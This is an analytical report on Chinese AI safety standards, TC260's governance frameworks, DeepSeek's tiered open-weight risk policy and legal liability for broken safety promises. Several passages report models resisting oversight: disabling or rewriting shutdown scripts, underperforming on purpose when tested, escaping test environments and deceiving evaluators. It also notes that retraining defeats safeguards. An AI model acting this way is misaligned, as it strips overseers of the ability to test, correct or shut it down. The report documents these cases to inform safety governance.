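Very little of this is made public beyond the names of the services that pass. Under the standard, a provider also tells users whom the service is for, what its limits are, roughly which models and algorithms it uses and what personal information it collects, but this list does not include test results.

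The regulator has recently enforced the rules more actively. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI services, including those that had never filed, and in June it opened a website where people can report violations, according to Legal 500.

### What the standard measures

The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

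| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
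| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries. The provider has to update the library every week and the question banks every month.

The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass the test by making its chatbot refuse everything political, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

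A pass rate of 90% is stricter than it may look, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers and the rate applies to the model's raw output, before any outside filtering. Its bigger weakness is that it averages across all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each political or discrimination risk, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 on each. A model could fail all 25 questions on one risk and still score 97.5% overall.

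An average is a reasonable way to measure insults or factual errors, where each bad answer does limited damage, but a poor way to measure help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer could be enough. The standard doesn't measure such help, and none of its 31 risks is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could count bomb-making instructions as a danger to national security, but would still be judging only whether the answer is forbidden. American testers try to find out whether an answer would let someone do something they couldn't have done without the model, which is much harder to determine.

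GB/T 45654 is formally a recommended standard, so companies don't have to follow it. Mandatory national standards in China have numbers that begin with GB rather than GB/T. Legal 500 notes that regulators widely refer to recommended standards when they judge whether a company has obeyed the law, so a provider that ignores the standard takes a risk with its filing. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

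### How filing shapes what companies write

A Chinese provider has to show that it reached the 90% pass rate, but doesn't have to explain why that rate is right. It mostly writes records, and much of the assessment consists of checking that these exist and are complete. An American company has to explain in its framework why it chose its thresholds, because nobody else sets them.

The records also describe a service that is ready for launch, so they don't cover what the company would do if a future model turned out to be dangerous, which is what a capability threshold is meant to specify. Some records would also be awkward to publish. A list of 10,000 forbidden keywords would embarrass the company and the regulator, and would help users get around the filter.

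Companies have a say in the rules, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the standard, along with universities and state laboratories. Their ideas about good testing can end up in this shared text, where outsiders can't tell which company wanted what, whereas in the United States OpenAI and Anthropic put such ideas in documents under their own names.

The filing system therefore explains the content and secrecy of Chinese safety documents well, but it explains less well why companies publish nothing else. Filing doesn't prevent a company from also publishing a framework, just as reporting to the AI Office doesn't prevent Google from publishing one. Zhipu promised one in Seoul after the filing rules had taken effect.

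### TC260's three frameworks

Chinese policy has come to address severe risks mainly through TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which works under the internet regulator. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to promote agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. The framework lists risks and recommended measures for everyone who develops or uses AI, so it differs from a company's frontier safety framework despite the similar name.

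The first version already covered loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described that version's treatment of frontier risks as substantial.

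TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it kept the structure of the first version but refined the list of risks and added principles for grading them. Sheehan and Singer point to three other changes:

- **Open models.** TC260 warned that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can more easily train malicious versions. The recommended remedy was only to assess such flaws better, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.
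- **Weapons.** TC260 recommended keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it under the regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies. Most of its new material concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and embodied AI, such as robots. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

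#### Self-improvement and loss of control in version 3.0

In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through "recursive self-improvement", and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for a similar danger, which it defined as a doubling of the normal pace of progress. TC260's preface calls for vigilance but does not set a numerical threshold.

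The passages on loss of control are more concrete than those in earlier versions. TC260 lists models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box of examples describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

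American and British evaluators worry about the same kinds of behaviour, which are no longer confined to models from outside China. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at the British AI Security Institute in August 2026. This weakens the argument that Chinese developers have no frontier framework because their models are not capable enough to need one.

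One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always" under human control, with laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. TC260 also wants to develop shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, but this is an aim for future research, so companies can't follow them yet.

#### Open models and the grading of risks

TC260 criticises open and closed models about equally. It says people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. With a closed model, it says, the company designs the safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly check them and users can't adjust them. American developers also make the criticism about open models, while the one about closed models suits China because its leading AI companies mostly release their models' weights.

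The document also shows how broad the term anquan is. Its list of risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which no American framework would classify as a danger from a model.

The first appendix contains principles for grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. The safeguards should match the grade. American companies similarly tie safeguards to capability thresholds, but two of the three factors here describe how people use a model, not what it can do. The same model could get a low grade in a video game and a high one in a power station, whereas a capability threshold applies wherever people use the model, and even before anyone uses it.

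The level of intelligence is the factor closest to a capability threshold. Regulators would still have to define the levels and the tests for them before a company could use this factor to decide whether to release a model. TC260 began looking for organisations to help write a formal grading standard ten days after it released version 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer.

### Which parts are binding

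Version 3.0 of the safety framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026).

Chinese advice can become law quickly. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that such plans had come to include frontier risks. By September 2025, a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content was in force. But that standard is another rule about content, so it isn't good evidence that the passages on loss of control will become law as quickly.

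Two further documents from 2025 add no binding rules on severe risks. The revised Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it creates no new binding duties for developers. The same issue describes TC260's AI emergency response guidelines, which classify and grade incidents but do not explicitly cover frontier risks.

In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which brings loss of control closer to everyday supervision than TC260's frameworks do.

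### Ethics committees

China's first nationwide rules on AI ethics review took effect in March 2026, on a trial basis. Earlier ethics guidelines had no means of enforcement. Legal 500 describes a system with two levels. An organisation has to set up its own ethics committee, which reviews most of its AI activities. Certain risky activities may also need a review by outside experts:

- systems that can influence human behaviour;
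- models with a significant effect on public opinion;
- highly autonomous AI in settings where safety is critical.

The government supports this with a national registration platform, a database of experts and centres that help with reviews.

The ethics review rules could matter more for frontier AI than the filing system does. They cover research and development as well as finished services, so they can apply to a model that the public never uses. They also give a company an internal committee to examine risky work, a little like the groups at Anthropic or Google DeepMind that approve releases. DeepSeek has such a committee.

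An ethics committee reviews an activity for concerns ranging from bias and discrimination to loss of human control. Legal 500's account of the rules includes no level of dangerous capability at which the committee must refuse approval, and no duty to publish its reasons. A committee of a company's own employees may also find it hard to stop a flagship model, as critics say of American companies' internal bodies.

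### The state benchmark and the plans for an AI law

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began building a national safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The centre argued that existing frameworks didn't meet the needs of safety governance and that companies needed a common testing platform.

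The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the generative AI standard, which the same centre helped to draft, so the centre has probably reused that list. If so, the benchmark will make results easier to compare and add tests against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), but it won't measure whether a model can help to build a weapon or automate AI research.

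Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, told state media (央广网) that the country urgently needs regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Such tests would help with severe risks too, because a safeguard that fails against jailbreaks would also fail to block dangerous requests.

A general AI law could change more. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the government has published no draft. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into such a law.

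Scholars have also drafted AI laws. One draft, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator, give developers of foundation models special duties and require a licence for high-risk activities. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would require closer supervision of advanced AI and set out who is liable for harm. Neither draft has legal force. If the government chose licensing, developers would probably write even more documents for officials. Special duties for foundation models would at least shift the focus of regulation from the service to the model.

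### Does China now require anything like a frontier safety framework?

None of the binding Chinese rules described here sets out a complete safety framework for AI developers. Several parts of one exist, but they are spread over different documents and only some are compulsory.

| Part of a frontier safety framework | Nearest Chinese equivalent | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of severe risks | TC260's frameworks | No |
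| Capability thresholds | TC260's grading by setting, intelligence and scale | No |
| Tests before release | Tests for the 31 risks in the generative AI standard | Filing is; the standard's numbers formally aren't |
| An internal body that reviews risks | The ethics committee | Yes |
| A promise to stop | The regulator's power to keep a service off the market | Yes, but the regulator decides |
| Publication | Notices to users about a service's uses and limits | Formally no |

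The compulsory parts of China's system deal mostly with ordinary harms, while the parts about severe harms are advisory. A company could pass every test for its filing without checking whether its model can carry out a cyberattack. It could also follow TC260's advice closely and leave no public record of having done so.

The gap may reflect indecision among China's leaders more than a lack of concern. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", and *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that Chinese leaders had raised AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". Version 3.0 is consistent with that view, since it describes the dangers in detail but doesn't specify who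 must do what about them.

A Chinese developer that wants to publish thresholds today can take its list of dangers from TC260 and cite official policy as a reason to take those dangers seriously. It would have to choose the thresholds itself, as American companies do.

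## DeepSeek's 2026 risk policy and the Shanghai framework it draws on

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It resembles an American frontier safety framework more closely than anything a leading Chinese developer had previously published about its own models. DeepSeek still plans to release its weights openly, so much of the policy concerns when it may do so. The company's idea of unacceptable risk draws on a framework that two Chinese organisations wrote for developers in general.

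### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Companies do not have to use the framework. Version 2.0 followed on 19 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

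In the framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation. If a model is in the red zone, the developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public.

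One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The prescribed tests include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of biology, but not that it could guide someone through growing a pathogen. As in American frameworks, the red line describes real-world harm but the tests measure something easier, so somebody has to decide which score is too high.

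The two lines come from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a Shanghai AI Laboratory paper which argues that AI safety should advance as fast as AI capability. The paper presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" approaches such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Shanghai framework therefore derives partly from the American format, as its creators acknowledged from the start.

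### How to analyse a threat

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published a companion to the framework for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adopt the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and analyse each threat along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what controls.
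- **Threat source:** who or what could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without extra safeguards, especially the abilities an attacker would otherwise lack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example by repairing software quickly or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

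A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Evaluators have no formula for this and have to make an overall judgement.

A developer that publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding security flaws in software loses control over the model. Its users then range from ordinary people who copy a published jailbreak to groups with nearly as much money and expertise as the developer. If a professional team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users only have to download it.

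Releasing a model's weights changes the environment and the threat sources, even though the model is no better at finding flaws. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. But defenders can also run the model on their own computers to find and fix flaws. If they are faster than the attackers, society can tolerate a more capable model.

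This is a sensible way to think about the danger, but it makes the threshold hard to check. Two honest evaluators with the same test results could disagree about how quickly hospitals will update their software, and so about whether the developer should release the model.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to simulate the worst case before release by retraining their own model for misuse. The test is useful because most safeguards built into a model are fragile. In research they cite, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up much better against retraining, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

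### What the Shanghai tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the first version of the framework to a range of frontier models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report covering seven risk areas. None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. But most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds.

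The persuasion result is hard to interpret. If most models on the market are past an early-warning line, either the danger has arrived or the line is too low to give much warning. The report notes several limits in its methods, so the result is better read as a reason for closer study than as proof of danger.

The Shanghai report's reassuring finding on cyber offence may also be out of date. In August 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices in Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The monitor and the Shanghai report are separate projects, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the green-zone results from mid-2025 don't establish that successor models from late 2026 are in the green zone too.

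### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company asks, for each risk, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The answer to the last question depends on how people get the model. DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and a programming interface, and as downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) explains that each channel needs its own approval, so a model that is safe enough for the website may not be safe enough to download. Before it releases any weights, DeepSeek tests the model on all four risks with its filters off.

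Testing without the filters improves on testing the website's version, but besides avoiding filters, attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Neither 程 nor ChinaTechNews mentions retraining as part of DeepSeek's tests. If the tests left it out, they could underestimate what a skilled attacker would get out of the weights.

The same problem affects the question about the model's tendencies. Liu reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to do so. The distinction is useful for a hosted service, since the company controls which version people use. It is less reassuring for open weights, because anyone who can retrain the model can change its tendencies.

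DeepSeek had also hired Concordia AI to test one of its models. Concordia reported in November 2026 that the model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, and did so more often without the service's filters.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through a programming interface. It uses this comparison to place the model in a tier for each of the four risks.

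| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without the service's filters; considering a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
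| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to assess how far the model's residual risk is from an unacceptable outcome. The policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews, but sets no fixed numerical limits and relies on expert judgement.

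DeepSeek estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and how uncertain these estimates are. It also records how much the new model adds to existing risk (its marginal contribution) and how the risk builds up over time (its cumulative contribution). Several releases that each add little risk can together add a lot.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu adds that it can bring in outside experts when necessary. China's ethics review rules already require organisations to have such a committee, but the policy makes DeepSeek's committee responsible for a specific decision about model weights.

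DeepSeek also keeps its evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder to bend the test results.

### An example: average overall, but dangerous in one area

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is unremarkable overall but as good at cyberattacks as the best closed model. Suppose also that evaluators score dangerous abilities from 0 to 100, and that the strongest open-weight model gets 60 in every area and the best closed model gets 80. DeepSeek doesn't use such a scale, so the numbers are only an illustration.

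| Risk area | Score of the new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 44 | L1 |

DeepSeek rates each risk separately, so the model is in L3 for cyberattacks and faces the strictest conditions. If DeepSeek used the average instead, the model would score (80 + 50 + 62 + 44) ÷ 4 = 59, which is below the strongest open-weight model. That would put it in L1, and it could be released under the standard procedure.

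Before DeepSeek can release the weights, it has to:

1. test the model on all four risks without the service's filters;
2. carry out red-line analyses for cyberattacks and for manipulation;
3. show that the remaining cyberattack risk is below the red line by a safety margin, and record this internally;
4. put the required safeguards in place and consider a staged release, at least because of the L2 rating for manipulation;
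5. get the ethics committee's approval;
6. publish a model card which states that it assessed the model under the policy.

If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, it has to withhold the weights for now. It could pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If retraining lowered the model's cyberattack score to 70, the model would be in L2. To reach L1 in that area, the score would have to fall below 60, and the model would probably lose much of its usefulness to security researchers.

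The original version could still appear on DeepSeek's website if it got separate approval. The filters work there, and the company can change them later if they turn out to be too weak.

### The case for a comparative threshold

DeepSeek's tiers are comparative thresholds, which judge a model against others already available, like the EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models. The main argument for them is that the harm a release adds matters more than the total harm the model could do. If a criminal can already download a more dangerous model, releasing a less dangerous one adds little harm. A company that withheld it would lose users and protect hardly anyone.

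Comparing two models is also much easier than forecasting a catastrophe. Evaluators can give both models the same test and see which does better, even if they don't know what score would mean a model could help someone shut down a power grid. Outsiders can repeat much of this testing once the weights are public.

Finally, a comparative threshold doesn't go out of date. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests became outdated too quickly. DeepSeek's reference models change whenever somebody releases a better one, so the company doesn't have to rewrite its policy.

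### What happens when rivals move

The disadvantage is that a careless rival can loosen DeepSeek's rules. If another company releases the weights of a model that scores 85 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model with a score of 80 becomes weaker than the strongest open-weight model and drops from L3 to L1 in that area. The model is as dangerous as before, but its cyberattack ability no longer requires a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

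This is the right result if releases are judged by the extra harm they cause, because attackers who want a hacking model will take the one that scores 85. That reasoning is less convincing when many companies move in small steps. One releases a model that scores 64, the next a model that scores 68, and so on up to 80. Each can truthfully say that it added only four points, but together they have raised the best score available to the public from 60 to 80. A fixed limit of 75 would have stopped them at 72.

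DeepSeek has partly guarded against this. It records the cumulative contribution, and in L2 and L3 it has to compare the model with a red line that doesn't depend on rivals. But L1 has no red-line analysis, so if the strongest open-weight model were already past a red line, DeepSeek could release anything weaker under its standard assessment. DeepSeek could close this gap by requiring a red-line analysis above some fixed level of ability, whatever rivals have released.

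Decisions in other countries can also make the threshold stricter. Only closed models that people can use through a programming interface count for L3, so a model that an American company keeps to itself doesn't raise the threshold. When Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, it removed one source of upward pressure on the threshold. If the other American companies did the same and DeepSeek kept improving, DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner and its rules would apply earlier. A race among American companies would have the opposite effect, and neither change would require negotiation.

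### The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold applies regardless of what a company's rivals do. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model gives significant help, and a model that crosses it still does so when ten other companies release similar models. This makes a fixed threshold better at limiting total risk, which is presumably what most people want from a safety commitment.

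The threshold is harder to apply, though, because someone has to decide what counts as significant help. The company might also end up withholding a model even though the same help is available elsewhere. If withholding models becomes expensive enough, the company will be tempted to rewrite the threshold.

In practice, the American frameworks aren't entirely fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both consider rivals when deciding how to respond to a dangerous model, while DeepSeek considers them when deciding how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek's approach works well for identifying which models need a close look. It would be too weak as the only protection, and it is fairly close to being the only protection for L1 models.

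### The risks compared with Brussels and Shanghai

DeepSeek's four risks are almost the same as the four in the EU Code of Practice and the red lines of the Shanghai framework.

| EU Code of Practice | Shanghai framework, version 2.0 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Biological risks; chemical safety risks | Chemical and biological risks |
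| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control, including self-replication and self-improvement |

The clearest difference is that the Code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek may have left them out because the Shanghai framework has no separate red line for them. The omission probably matters less than leaving out biological weapons would, since a nuclear weapon needs materials that are very hard to get.

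DeepSeek departs from one of its Chinese predecessors, however, by testing for loss of control before it releases weights. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of those they identify for open-weight release, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

### Which borrowings are certain

DeepSeek clearly acknowledges a source only in its reference to the Shanghai red lines. The other borrowings are inferred from the wording, some more strongly than others.

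The best evidence concerns the companion framework from Concordia AI and Zhipu. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight systems speed up academic research, drive economic innovation, increase transparency, let data stay under local governance, and complement closed systems with customisable defences that reduce dependence on a single point of failure. 程's account of DeepSeek's policy lists the same five benefits in the same order, including the reference to a single point of failure, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The two texts also share the idea that the question is often which channel to use for a release, rather than whether to release.

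It is less clear who borrowed from whom. The companion framework came out a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy, so DeepSeek could have taken the passage from it. But Concordia AI was working with DeepSeek on the model evaluation at about the same time, and the two may have exchanged drafts or advice.

The evidence for European influence is weaker but still good. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", which is central to the AI Act, and treats "frontier risk" as a synonym. IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy concerns risks from "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the Act also uses "high-impact capabilities" to describe what gives a model systemic risk. In Liu's summary, loss of control means that people may no longer be able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, which is nearly the Code's definition.

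DeepSeek would have a practical reason to use European terms. It hasn't signed the Code, and a policy that covers most of the Code's named risks could help it show compliance with the Act in another way. The company may also have picked up the terms from the international debate, where they are now common.

American work influenced DeepSeek's policy at least indirectly, through the Shanghai paper, which built on Anthropic's policy. These accounts contain no evidence that DeepSeek copied an American framework directly.

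### What DeepSeek will publish and what it keeps private

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report when appropriate. The card will give the usual product details, such as size, licence and intended uses, and state that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. According to 程, this statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the main conclusions and the reasons for the release decision.

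This is a lot more than DeepSeek used to disclose. When it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the company did not appear to have tested the model for safety before deployment. It may have done some testing in private. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* had cited a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Under the new policy, outsiders will at least be able to tell whether testing took place.

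Outsiders may not learn how close a model is to a red line. DeepSeek has to record the safety margin for an L3 model, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. A reader of the model card could therefore learn that DeepSeek considered the margin sufficient, but not how large it was. The public document summarizes the policy, so DeepSeek may also have more detailed, unpublished rules.

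Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can almost carry out would help attackers. Anthropic also redacts its reports. But a mistake would do the most damage at the L3 tier, where the public also has to rely most on DeepSeek's word. DeepSeek has already worked with an independent reviewer, and it could reduce this problem by showing one the full analysis before release.

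### What other Chinese developers have

Zhipu comes closest. Three of its employees contributed to the open-weight framework, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Zhipu gave more people access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice.

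But the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Zhipu to a particular tier, test or decision for its next model, so it isn't really the company framework that Zhipu promised in Seoul. Zhipu has shown that it can hold back weights for safety reasons, and it has helped write down how others should do so. It could turn the framework into a company policy with fairly little work.

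Moonshot has taken measures for a single model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 it reduced the model's hacking abilities before releasing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It did this by cutting data about hacking, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This safeguard should last after release, and it may do more good than a long policy. But outsiders can't tell from it what Moonshot will do with its next model.

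Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent don't appear to have published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks by title for five American developers but none for Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, and METR's December 2025 list included no Chinese frameworks. Of these companies, only DeepSeek is known to have published one since.

All of these companies face the same filing rules and national standards, and several release open weights, so neither Chinese law nor open weights can explain why DeepSeek has published a policy and Alibaba hasn't. DeepSeek's fame may be part of the reason, since foreign critics had singled it out for its lack of safety testing. It could also draw on a Chinese framework with ready-made red lines and an evaluator that was already testing its model.

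## Legal liability for a broken safety promise

A developer that breaks a published safety commitment faces different laws in different countries. Most are general laws on advertising, securities and accidents, which lawmakers wrote without frontier AI in mind.

Suppose an American, a French and a Chinese developer each publish the same promise: "We will not release a model that reaches Level 3 for biological weapons without a tested filter that blocks dangerous requests." Each then releases a Level 3 model before the filter is ready but leaves the promise on its website. In one case, nobody is hurt and a journalist discovers the breach; in the other, a criminal uses the model's advice to poison several people.

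The companies are fictional, and each serves customers only in its home market. A real developer that sells in all three markets could face all of these laws at once.

### The American developer

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act on a broken safety promise even if nobody gets hurt, because the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The agency would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

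The company might reply that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its developer's policy on biological weapons. That is plausible for a student who wants help with homework, but less so for a hospital or a bank. The argument is also harder to make if the company uses its policy to reassure the public. Anthropic pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it answered criticism before its planned share sale, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

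A promise about the future isn't deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or if it left the sentence online after deciding to break it, as in the example.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for customers through the courts. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, that restricts what the company may claim and can require outside assessments. A company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. There is good evidence that the FTC enforces published promises, but it comes from privacy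 cases rather than cases about catastrophic risk.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator comparing a company's claims with its conduct would ask for these documents. But the FTC can also pursue unfair practices that involve no false claim, and the subpoenas don't accuse either company of breaking a safety commitment.

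On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company's prospectus also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. If politics influences whom the FTC investigates, a company's legal risk will depend on whether it has political enemies as well as on whether it keeps its promises.

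California's attorney general could sue as well if the sentence stood in a framework under SB 53, which bans false statements about compliance.

#### Investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If the American developer repeated its sentence there, investors could sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They would have to show that the sentence was false or misleading when the registration statement took effect and that it concerned something a reasonable investor would care about, but they would not have to prove intent.

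Suppose the developer sold 100 million shares at $50 each, and the price had fallen to $40 when investors sued. They could claim up to $10 a share, or $1 billion in total. If the developer proved that half of the fall came from a general slump in technology shares, the maximum would be $500 million. Either amount is far more than the fine under SB 53, and investors could claim it even if nobody had been physically harmed.

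Investors could also sue over statements outside the prospectus, such as the sentence on the website, but they would then have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them.

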